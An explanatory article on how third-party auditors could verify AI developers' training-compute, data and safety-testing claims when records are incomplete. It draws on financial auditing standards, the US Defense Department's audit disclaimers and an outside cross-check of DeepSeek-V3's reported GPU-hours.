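# Auditing frontier AI compute and training claims when the records are incomplete

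## What an audit of compute and training claims must establish

Companies that build the most capable AI models ("frontier" models) publish many claims about how they built them, such as how much computing power, or compute, went into a model, what data it learned from, and which dangerous abilities staff tested for before release. Outsiders can rarely check these claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as third parties rigorously verifying developers' claims about safety and security, and judging their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep but secure access to non-public information. That access can include training processes, compute allocation, governance records and interviews with staff.

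A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. The evaluator gives a model questions or tasks and scores the answers. The scores may show whether the model can write working malware, but they give at best a rough idea of how much compute was used to train it, and they can't show whether the company ran the same test a month earlier and got a worse result. A developer's own report covers more ground, but its claims are what the auditor has to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* accepts self-reporting as a starting point but says it cannot replace outside verification. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are meant to grade audits by how much they still rely on the company's word.

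### Training runs, units and records

In a training run, a developer passes data through a model in many small steps and, after each step, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for two to four months. Developers usually train a model in several runs, first a long pre-training run on general data and then shorter runs that refine its behaviour.

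The unit for the total is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 of them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give two ways of arriving at the figure. One starts from the hardware:

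training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieved, typically 20 to 60 percent for language models. The other starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments, takes about four, so the short formula multiplies by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more.

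Chip operators measure compute in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires a utilisation figure. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days on that cluster. It takes about 53 million GPU-hours at 20 percent and 18 million at 60 percent. An auditor with a perfect count of GPU-hours but no utilisation record therefore knows the FLOP total only to within a factor of three.

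A compute total also depends on what it includes. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that feeds directly into the final model's parameters and exclude failed experiments and abandoned branches, although these can use a great deal of compute. Two honest people could therefore publish quite different totals for the same model, so the auditor has to establish which total the developer meant before examining the logs.

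The evidence itself comes in several kinds, and each has a blind spot.

| Record | What it documents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Which chips the developer owns or rents, and where | What the chips did |
| Scheduler log | Which job ran on which chips, and when | Whether the job's label is true; jobs outside the scheduler |
| Checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) | The states a model passed through | Other models and other runs |
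| Invoices | Computing time that a cloud provider billed | Work on the developer's own chips; the purpose of the work |
| Power data | How much electricity a site drew, and when | Which job drew it |
| Dataset manifest | The files or sources listed for a run | Data that never made the list |
| Evaluation log | Which test ran on which model version, with what settings and score | Tests that nobody logged |

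### Three families of claim

Some claims are about how much compute a developer used and how it divided that compute among training, research, safety work and serving customers. One example is "We trained this model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP." Inventories, scheduler logs, invoices and power data are the most direct evidence for checking such claims.

Other claims concern a model's origin and training data. For example, a developer might claim that its released model came from a particular training run and that the run used no customer conversations. The auditor would want checkpoints, training code and the dataset manifest, since invoices are nearly useless for checking this kind of claim.

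The last family of claims covers safety tests and their results, such as "before release we tested this version for help with biological weapons, and it scored below our limit". The evaluation log has to show the model version as well as the score, because a test of an earlier checkpoint supports a different claim. Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

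Different kinds of claims rely on different records, so losing one record can weaken some claims much more than others. If a company deletes its intermediate checkpoints, an auditor can still add up the GPU-hours but may be unable to show that the released model came from the training run in question.

### Accuracy and completeness

A developer's declaration is accurate if what it states is right, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) base their scheme for checking AI treaties on this distinction, which they take from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear programmes.

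Accuracy is the easier of the two to establish because the auditor can check a recorded run against other evidence. If a scheduler log lists a run on 16,000 chips from early March to early May, the auditor can look for checkpoints with matching dates, a power trace that rises and falls on the right days, and an invoice for the hours. The auditor can also compare the results of the two compute formulas. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, while noting that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They also concede that the method is weak when every input comes from the developer, who could falsify the inputs consistently.

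None of these checks can detect a run that the log omits, because there is no entry to test. If someone removes a run from the log, the result can look exactly like the log of a company that never did that run.

How much incomplete records matter depends on the claim. Baker and colleagues argue that when a rule requires a company to do something, a verifier needs to establish only that the declared work happened as described. When a rule forbids something, the verifier must account for everything else the company could have been doing. "We ran the test" is a positive claim, while "We trained no model above 10^25 FLOP" is a negative one. "These are all the tests we ran" is also negative, though less obviously, because it means that no other tests were run.

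Compute claims can at least be checked by a method called compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which a developer who wants to prove that it did not carry out a large run verifies every workload in its data centres and shows that together they use up the full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes subtracting the verified uses from what the chips could have done and checking whether enough compute is left over for a violation.

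In a hypothetical case, ten thousand H100-class chips supply 21.6 million GPU-hours over a 90-day quarter, and the auditor can tie 20.5 million of them to verified jobs. That leaves 1.1 million unexplained. At peak 16-bit throughput, the chips could have performed about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours, or about twice that at 8-bit precision. Both totals are below 10^25, so the auditor can confirm that the unexplained hours held no complete run of that size, even without learning what they were used for. But those hours could easily have held a smaller run, and a developer could combine them with unexplained hours from other quarters.

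The sum also assumes that the inventory lists every cluster and that the job labels are true, neither of which the logs can establish. A training job logged as customer service would go unnoticed in the verified total. Baker and colleagues observe that a developer with something to hide will target the weakest check, so strong evidence about known clusters gives little assurance if nobody has looked for unknown ones.

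Completeness therefore usually requires evidence from outside the developer's own systems. Cloud providers hold some of this evidence, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they calculate each large customer's total FLOP from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. That would help less where the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, or where the developer spreads its work over several providers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a more ambitious method, still at the research stage. The verifier would record a timestamped hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic.

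### Four causes of a gap

Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that it would be more likely to be missing if the claim were false than if it were true. That depends largely on how the gap came about.

Some records never existed. Several AI companies offer customers "zero data retention", which leaves no stored prompts for an auditor to examine. Standard monitoring tools cannot divide a chip's utilisation between two programs that share it. An auditor can learn something about the developer's record-keeping from such gaps, but almost nothing about whether the claim is true. The auditor can still test the developer's reason for not having the records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add roughly 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model, so privacy is a much better reason than expense for not keeping it.

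A lost record once existed, so the auditor can look for other evidence that should remain, such as a backup, an invoice or a power trace. The pattern of the loss is also informative. A disk failure that wipes a week of logs for a whole cluster is about as likely to happen to an honest company as to a dishonest one. Logs that are missing for only one job, or that disappeared after the auditor asked for them, are much more suspicious.

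Withholding is different because the developer knows what the record contains and has chosen not to show it. In nuclear non-proliferation, Baker and colleagues note, inspectors may presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, and a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach. That presumption does not transfer directly to a company that invited an auditor voluntarily and signed no such terms, because companies have sound reasons to guard model parameters, training methods and users' data. A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when the auditor has offered a safe way to inspect the record, such as on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. Even then, the auditor knows only that the company refused, and not what the record contains.

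The last cause is a record that is present but unexplained, typically a block of GPU-hours with no stated purpose. The auditor has evidence that something ran, and often a good idea of how much computation it used. The explanation may be innocent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding first ask for clarification, then focus its checks on the machines or staff in doubt, and then demand more intrusive access if needed.

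A scope limitation is any gap that keeps the auditor from getting evidence needed for a conclusion, whatever the cause, including refused access or lack of time. Accounting standards have long set out how a limitation changes the wording of a conclusion, depending on how much of the claim it affects. If a developer has lost one week of scheduler logs from a ten-week run, about a tenth of the GPU-hour count is in doubt, and invoices may supply the missing figure. The loss weakens a claim that nothing else ran on the cluster much more, because another job could have run that week. It does not affect the score on a safety test that the developer ran and logged a month later.

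## How accounting standards handle missing evidence

Financial auditors have long dealt with missing evidence, such as a warehouse that nobody counted or a foreign partner that won't open its books. Written standards set out what to try next and how to word the result. Many countries follow *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues for audits of financial statements. Auditors of companies listed in the United States instead follow *AS 3105* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which agrees with ISA 705 on most points and is stricter on a few.

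An audit of compute or safety tests would fall under neither. The international board has a separate standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is a national edition of it. The standard follows the same logic in more general terms and uses "conclusion" where financial auditors write "opinion". The detailed rules on missing evidence are in ISA 705.

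### Two questions that decide the wording

An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion has two questions to answer. One is whether the evidence shows that the accounts are wrong or is too thin to tell. The other is how far the error, or the possible error, reaches. The IAASB puts the answers in a table:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence of a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
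| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Missing records alone therefore never lead to an adverse opinion, however many are missing. The PCAOB also bars auditors from responding to material errors with a disclaimer, which would conceal what they know.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing on US military accounts, defines an error as material if it could change what a reader decides or concludes. The PCAOB tells auditors to weigh the nature of an item as well as its amount. A 3 percent error in a training-compute total would usually be immaterial, but it would be material if it moved the total from 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.02 × 10^25, across the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

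The IAASB counts an effect as pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items in the accounts, if it is confined to items that make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts. The board sets no percentage and leaves the decision to the auditor.

Two of its model reports illustrate that judgement. In both, a company owns a stake in another business, and the auditor gets no access to that business's management or auditors. The auditor qualifies the opinion in the first report, where the stake is material but not pervasive to the accounts, and disclaims an opinion in the second, where the stake makes up over 90 percent of the company's net assets.

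The wording of the auditor's opinion therefore depends on how the gap could affect the claim, and the gap's size matters only through that effect. Suppose a developer declares that it used 100 million GPU-hours in a year: 60 million for training, 35 million for serving customers and 5 million for safety research. The auditor confirms the total, but the purpose labels no longer exist for one cluster, which supplied 6 million of those hours. The developer had counted 4 million of them as safety research and 2 million as training.

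| Claim | Declared (million GPU-hours) | Range the records allow | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 100 | Clean |
| Training | 60 | 58 to 64 | Qualified, or clean if a 7 percent error would change no reader's decision |
| Safety research | 5 | 1 to 7 | Disclaimer |

The auditor can confirm only a fifth of the safety figure, although the missing labels cover just 6 percent of the year's compute.

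ISA 705 also allows for an extremely rare case in which the auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but still disclaims an opinion, because the uncertainties could interact in ways that make their combined effect impossible to assess.

### What the auditor must try first

Under ISA 705, a missing document creates a scope limitation only if the auditor can't get the evidence in another way. The PCAOB's *AI 23*, a set of auditing interpretations unrelated to artificial intelligence, applies the same rule to stock counts. If the auditor could not attend the count but obtained sufficient assurance by other means, there is no significant limitation and the report need not mention one. Similarly, an auditor of AI compute claims who replaces a lost week of scheduler logs with a cloud provider's usage records could leave the conclusion on total compute unmodified.

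Limitations can come from events outside the organisation's control, such as the destruction of its records. They can come from the auditor's own circumstances, such as an appointment that came too late for the stock count. Or management can impose them, for example by keeping the auditor out of the warehouse. The decision table treats all of these alike, but a restriction that management imposes during the audit, and that seems likely to change the opinion, sets off a fixed sequence under ISA 705:

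1. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells those who oversee management, normally the board, and looks for other ways to get the evidence.
3. If the evidence is still missing and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion.
4. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit. Where withdrawal is impractical or the law forbids it, the auditor disclaims.

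Before withdrawing, the auditor has to tell the board about any misstatements already found that would have changed the opinion. The auditor may also have a legal duty to inform regulators or owners. An auditor who has nearly finished may choose to complete what is possible, issue a disclaimer that explains the restriction, and then withdraw. This would suit a voluntary AI audit better than withdrawing without a report, because if nobody was expecting a report, the public may never learn that the auditor withdrew.

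PCAOB standards are stricter about restrictions imposed by the client. If these significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion, and need not first consider whether a qualified opinion would be enough. If evidence about an uncertain matter once existed but is unavailable because of the company's record-retention policy, the auditor treats the gap as a scope limitation and considers a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. By analogy, the auditor would still face a scope limitation if a developer deleted its intermediate checkpoints every 30 days under a written policy.

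Auditors also ask management to sign a letter, for example to confirm that it has handed over all relevant records. This written representation supports other evidence but cannot replace it. One of the IAASB's examples of an imposed limitation is management stopping the auditor from asking outside parties to confirm account balances, which would not be a limitation if management's signature were enough. The letter is still useful because it makes named people answerable for a statement. Under the PCAOB's rules, when a former auditor wants to reissue an old report, management has to state in writing whether it has since learned anything that would change its earlier representations. In a compute audit, auditors will be most tempted to rely on a letter for claims such as "there were no other runs", where records help least. Several reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rest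 partly on developers' statements.

According to the audit-guidance site Ciferi's summary of ISAE 3000, an auditor must not accept work as an assurance engagement if the party hiring them sets a limit in advance that the auditor believes will lead to a disclaimer, unless a law requires the engagement. This rule applies if a developer wants a conclusion on "we trained no model above 10^25 FLOP" but will show the auditor only one of its four clusters. The auditor could instead offer to examine a narrower claim about that cluster, or to do work that ends in no conclusion.

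### What the report has to contain

ISA 705 prescribes the contents of a modified report in some detail, and a qualified report differs from a disclaimer in almost every part.

| Part of the report | Qualified because of missing evidence | Disclaimer because of missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Qualified Opinion" | "Disclaimer of Opinion" |
| What the auditor did | Audited the accounts | "Was engaged to audit" the accounts |
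| Verdict | Fair, except for the possible effects of the stated matter | No opinion |
| Reasons | What evidence was missing and why | What evidence was missing and why |
| Sufficiency of the evidence | Enough for a qualified opinion | Not enough for any opinion |
| Other known problems | Described | Described |

An auditor who has found an error makes an exception for its effects, but one who lacks evidence makes an exception for "possible" effects, because there may be no error. The PCAOB rejects a qualification worded as an exception for the limitation itself, because readers need to know which numbers might be wrong. Both boards also rule out the phrase "subject to" as too weak.

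When an auditor has found an error in a specific amount, ISA 705 requires the report to describe and quantify the effect, or to state that this is not practicable. Even if the auditor declines to give an opinion for a different reason, the report must describe any other problem that would have changed the opinion by itself. For example, if an audit covered both a developer's compute allocation and its safety-test scores, an auditor who declined to give an opinion because compute logs were missing would still have to report that one of the scores was wrong.

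Accounting standards limit what auditors can include when they disclaim an opinion. The PCAOB tells them not to list the procedures they performed, since a long list could overshadow the statement that there is no opinion. The IAASB bars a section on "key audit matters", the issues that took most of the auditor's attention, because discussing them could make the rest of the accounts look more credible than they are. An AI audit report would have the same problem if it described interviews, site visits and log samples at length before disclaiming an opinion.

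In the model report on the foreign stake, the auditor gives the amount at which the company carries the investment, lists the information and people that the auditor could not get access to, and states that it was therefore impossible to tell whether the amount needed correcting. The same pattern fits a training claim:

*Except for the possible effects of the matter described below, in our opinion the developer's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the final training run is fairly stated under the attached counting rule. The developer no longer holds scheduler logs for one of the run's ten weeks, to which it attributes 10 percent of the total, and we found no other record of that week's usage. We could not determine whether the figure needs correction.*

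A disclaimer on the safety-research hours in the earlier example would read differently:

*We were engaged to examine the developer's figure of 5 million GPU-hours for safety research. We do not express a conclusion on it. The developer no longer holds records showing the purpose of 4 million of those hours, and we could not establish the purpose by other means.*

Those drafts assume reasonable assurance, which supports a positive statement. Under ISAE 3000 an auditor may instead aim for limited assurance and report only whether anything has come up to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. This wording would be easy to abuse when records are missing, since an auditor who has seen no logs can truthfully report having noticed nothing suspicious. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text has two safeguards against this. First, the work must yield meaningful assurance, defined as assurance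 likely to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. Second, if the auditor can't reach that level and a qualified conclusion would not tell readers enough, the auditor must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw, just as in a reasonable-assurance engagement.

### Clean conclusions on parts of a subject

Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole, or gives an adverse one, may not include in the same report a clean opinion on a single statement or item under the same accounting rules. This holds even if the auditor is certain about an item such as the cash balance. The IAASB's reason is that a clean opinion on one part would contradict the conclusion on the whole. The PCAOB, which calls such statements piecemeal opinions, adds that they tend to overshadow the disclaimer. A company could quote the clean opinion on its cash and leave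 out the rest.

The ban applies only where the auditor has given a verdict on the accounts as a whole. ISA 705 allows one report to disclaim an opinion on a year's results and cash flows and give a clean opinion on the financial position at the year's end, because the auditor has not then disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The IAASB's *ISA 805 (Revised)* covers audits of single statements or items. The PCAOB likewise lets an auditor audit a balance sheet alone. It treats the engagement as having a limited objective, rather than a scope limitation, if the auditor has full access to the underlying records and applies every procedure that seems necessary.

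ISAE 3000 leaves more room for separate conclusions because it has no fixed equivalent of a set of accounts. An engagement can cover any information measured against stated criteria, and the conclusion may address a particular statement by the developer. Those definitions don't stop an auditor from treating a compute total, a statement about training data and a test result as three subjects, with a clean conclusion on the first and disclaimers on the others. The contradiction would return if the auditor also signed a conclusion on the developer's transparency report as a whole.

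Separate conclusions suit AI claims because the claims rest on very different records. A single conclusion on all of them would often be a disclaimer, which would hide whatever the auditor did establish. However, separate conclusions could let a developer submit only the claims with good records and advertise the clean conclusions. An auditor can reduce that risk by fixing the list of claims before seeing any records, and by printing disclaimers in the same place and type size as clean conclusions.

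Another option is a report with no conclusion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specific checks agreed with the client and reports the findings. ISAE 3000 does not treat this work as assurance. A finding might be that the practitioner compared 40 cloud invoices with the scheduler log, that 38 agreed to within 1 percent, and that the log had no entries for the other two. The practitioner reports missing evidence like any other finding, without special wording. But readers have to work out what the findings mean for the claim, and the client helped choose the checks. If the checks covered only invoices for declared training runs, even 40 matches would be no evidence that the developer had declared every run.

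### The US Defense Department's nine disclaimers

Auditors have issued a disclaimer of opinion on the accounts of the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) every year since its first full audit in 2018. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, it is the only one of 24 major federal agencies that has never received a clean opinion.

More than 1,600 auditors examined the Department of War's accounts for fiscal year 2025, which showed about $4.65 trillion in assets. According to the DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), the department could not provide enough reliable evidence that its statements were fair. The office also tracked 22 unclassified parts of the department that publish separately audited accounts. Eleven received clean opinions, one a qualified opinion and nine disclaimers. The remaining one, the Navy Working Capital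 Fund, was in the first year of a two-year audit and received no opinion.

The department received its ninth disclaimer, for fiscal year 2026, on 16 November 2026. Reports differ on how many of its 25 components received clean opinions. In *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, put the number at 14, which together hold 56 percent of the assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays reporting by the trade publication Breaking Defense, gives 12, with four more expected by February 2027, and gives 56 percent as the share of assets once those four are included. Hurst's count may include opinions that auditors had yet to sign, so 12 is the safer figure. Neither report says how many of the remaining components received qualified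 opinions and how many received disclaimers, so 2025 is still the latest year with a full breakdown.

A component can pass its audit even when the department fails, because each component's auditor judges only that component's accounts. The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for sixth straight year* lists the Military Retirement Fund, the Defense Contract Audit Agency and the agency that runs the military's grocery stores among those that passed in 2023. Unlike them, the Army, Navy and Air Force have to account for fleets of aircraft, as well as ships, buildings and spare parts around the world. The DoW OIG found that the systems meant to record the location, condition and value of such property often lacked the necessary controls.

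Most of the components with a 2025 opinion had a clean one, but those that received disclaimers held 43 percent of the department's assets and at least 64 percent of its budgetary resources, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is easily a substantial proportion of the whole under the IAASB's definition. The problems also extended beyond particular items. The DoW OIG found material weaknesses (faults in controls that could let a serious error through) in department-wide oversight and in the internal agencies that keep accounts and manage stock for other components. US government auditors follow the GAO's standards rather than ISA 705, but the types of opinion are the same.

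The clean opinions on components don't break the rule against piecemeal opinions, because each appears in a separate report on a separate set of accounts. They are not an opinion on the department, even taken together.

The department had also left the worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter out of its accounts. *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (Noury, 2025) reports that the auditors could not verify that the parts existed, whether the list of them was complete, or what they were worth. They still established that the omission was a material misstatement, and they reported this in the same set of findings as the disclaimer. Similarly, an AI auditor who found a cluster that the developer never declared could be unable to measure how much compute it supplied but still be certain that the declared total is incomplete.

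Newspapers call each disclaimer a failed audit, which is fair shorthand but can be misleading. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers After Pentagon Fails Another* points out that the result does not establish theft or fraud. It doesn't rule them out either. The audits have still been useful. The Congressional Research Service cites $4.3 billion in equipment and supplies that nobody had been tracking until Navy audits found them, and for 2025 the DoW OIG counts 2,485 written notices to the department and its components about what to fix.

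These auditors could not realistically withdraw, because a 1990 law requires the annual audit. Congress has set a deadline of the end of 2028 for a clean opinion on the department as a whole. The department is also merging accounts to reduce its separate opinions from 25 to eight. A gap that was pervasive in a small agency's accounts may become a minor item in a larger set, even though the records are still missing. AI auditors face the same choice of scope when they decide whether a compute claim covers one model, one data centre or the entire company.

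### Where the rules fit AI records badly

The decision table applies to AI fairly easily, but its preconditions are harder to meet. The first is an agreed way to measure. ISAE 3000 defines a misstatement as a difference, including an omission, between what was reported and what a proper measurement against the criteria would give. AI developers have no equivalent of the board that sets accounting rules for federal agencies, and no agreed rule for whether a training total includes failed experiments. If a developer publishes a total without stating its rule, an auditor may find a total twice as large and still be unable to call the published one wrong.

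Completeness is harder to check for safety tests. A developer's statement that "we completed our planned tests" could cover a run that crashed halfway, or leave out an engineer's informal trial of 20 prompts that produced an alarming answer. Without a definition of a test, the auditor cannot tell whether the list is complete.

As a partial remedy, the auditor and the developer could agree in writing on which runs count towards the total, which dates the claim covers and what qualifies as a test. According to Ciferi's summary, ISAE 3000 allows the parties to develop criteria for a single engagement, provided that the criteria meet conditions such as being neutral and easy to understand. The drawback is that two developers' audited totals might then follow different rules, which each developer would have helped write for itself.

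Bookkeeping is the second precondition. In its rules on uncertain matters, the PCAOB tells auditors to judge evidence by what is or should be available. A listed company has a legal duty to keep books, which gives its auditor a definite basis for deciding what should be available. Engineers keep most compute logs and evaluation records because they are useful, and delete them when they no longer are. An auditor can still qualify or disclaim an opinion, since the table applies regardless of fault. But the auditor has no standard for calling the record-keeping deficient, and a developer that keeps very little leaves future auditors little evidence that could contradict its claims. A law, or a contract that fixes retention periods before training starts, would solve part of this problem.

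ISAE 3000 also has preconditions for the auditors, who must follow an accountants' code of ethics, or rules at least as demanding, and belong to a firm with a comparable system of quality control. People outside the accounting profession may use the standard, but a research group that evaluates models can't claim to comply with it just by using terms such as "limited assurance".

Financial auditors can also seek evidence from the other party to a transaction. If a customer owes a company money, the debt should appear in the customer's books too, so the auditor can write to the customer and ask. Similarly, an auditor can check a claim about rented compute against the cloud provider's own record of the hours. But a safety test that a developer runs on its own chips, with its own staff, may leave no record anywhere else. If the developer's log of that test is missing, the auditor may have no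 alternative procedure.

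## DeepSeek-V3's training-compute figure, checked from outside

Outsiders can sometimes check a compute claim without the logs if the developer has published enough about the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made such a check possible in December 2024 with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The report puts the full training of its new language model at 2.788 million GPU-hours and the cost at $5.576 million. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls.

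| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (training on longer inputs) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek says the total covers only the "official training" of V3 and leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

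The columns add up, and each cost is the hours multiplied by $2, DeepSeek's assumed hourly rental price for an H800. The dollar figure is therefore an estimate, not a record of what anyone paid, and it doesn't help verify the hours. At $3 an hour, the estimate for the same run would be $8.4 million.

DeepSeek also says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. Multiplying that rate by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total from a rounded rate instead of adding up hours from a log. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gets the same total by the same multiplication, which confirms the arithmetic but not the rate.

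### Checking the hours against the model

V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The short formula for training compute needs the smaller number, because the chips do no calculations for the parts of the model that a token skips:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The pre-training hours come to 9.59 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged:

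3.29 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 9.59 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second

An H800 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, it has the same computing power as the H100 and differs only in its slower network connection. The implied utilisation is therefore 35 percent, well within the usual 20 to 60 percent. A result of 5 or 90 percent would have meant that at least one of the published numbers was wrong.

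But DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications at 8-bit precision, which doubles the theoretical peak. Measured against that peak, utilisation was 17 percent, which is low but has reasonable explanations. DeepSeek kept some operations at higher precision and set aside part of each chip's processing capacity to move data between machines. Without its scheme for overlapping communication with computation, communication would have taken about as long as the computation itself.

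Five months later, DeepSeek staff published a paper with figures that allow a better check. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token. The short formula gives a lower figure, 222 billion (six times 37 billion), partly because it leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones in the text. The paper also reports V3's measured training speed on 2,048 chips, calculated in two ways. One counts only the part of the attention calculation that the model needs, which excludes later tokens, and the other counts the whole calculation.

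| Method | Pre-training FLOP | Trillion FLOP per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short formula | 3.3 × 10^24 | 343 | 35% |
| 250 billion FLOP per token | 3.7 × 10^24 | 386 | 39% |
| Measured speed, needed attention only | 3.7 × 10^24 | 385 | 39% |
| Measured speed, all attention | 4.1 × 10^24 | 432 | 44% |

The two middle rows use different inputs but agree to within half a percent. All four rows describe the same run, and the highest total is 26 percent above the lowest only because the methods differ in what they count as an operation.

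Zhao and colleagues also report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours, which is 0.1 percent more than DeepSeek declared. The match is almost too close, because it leaves no time for chips to fail or for the run to stop and restart, although the same paper describes crashes as a common cause of costly restarts in long training jobs. DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll the model back, so any interruptions may have been short. But the published total looks like the hours that uninterrupted training would need, and a scheduler log might show that the cluster was busy with V3 for somewhat longer.

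An outside estimate also comes close. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) takes V3's dimensions from DeepSeek but estimates the amount of training data from a rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter. It calculates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10 percent below DeepSeek's total. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper compute. This is useful evidence that the claim is reasonable for a model of V3's size, but we can learn little from it about what DeepSeek actually did, since a developer can train on far more data than the rule suggests.

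### What the cross-check can and cannot detect

Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the token count, chip count and running time all come from DeepSeek and cannot be measured directly from the finished model.

The check would catch some false statements. If DeepSeek had trained on 30 trillion tokens in the hours it declared, each chip would have needed to run at 70 percent of its 16-bit peak, well above the usual range. But the check tests only the ratio of tokens to hours. If the true figures were 30 trillion tokens and 5.4 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek had reported about half of each, the implied utilisation would still be 35 percent. The later figures on speed don't remove this weakness, because they also describe a rate and come from the same company.

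So the published numbers are internally consistent, meaning that a model of this design could learn from this many tokens in this many hours on these chips. They don't show how much compute DeepSeek used on everything else, how many chips it owned, or where the training data came from. The only fact about the data that the formula uses is the number of tokens, so the result is the same whether they came from licensed books, scraped websites or another company's chatbot.

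Without access to the logs, an auditor would be safer reporting this work as agreed-upon procedures than as assurance. The auditor would report recomputing the declared hours from the published throughput and finding a difference of 0.1 percent, so readers could see that both numbers came from DeepSeek.

### The dispute over what the figure left out

Most of the public argument was about whether it was fair to compare the $5.6 million price with what American companies spend. In *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee, Allen said the comparison was unfair because the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments that had taught DeepSeek how to do the final run. He gave no source for the number of experiments, but DeepSeek's own statement supports his point that the figure excluded earlier experiments. He also said the figure omitted post-training, which is wrong for V3 because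 the cost table includes 5,000 GPU-hours for it.

The technical report is detailed enough for a rough estimate of the compute used in one excluded experiment. Before training V3, DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on a model about the size of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, using around a trillion tokens, and compared the result with 16-bit training. Zhao and colleagues give 155 billion FLOP per token for V2. If both versions ran for the full trillion tokens, the comparison took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8 percent of V3's pre-training compute.

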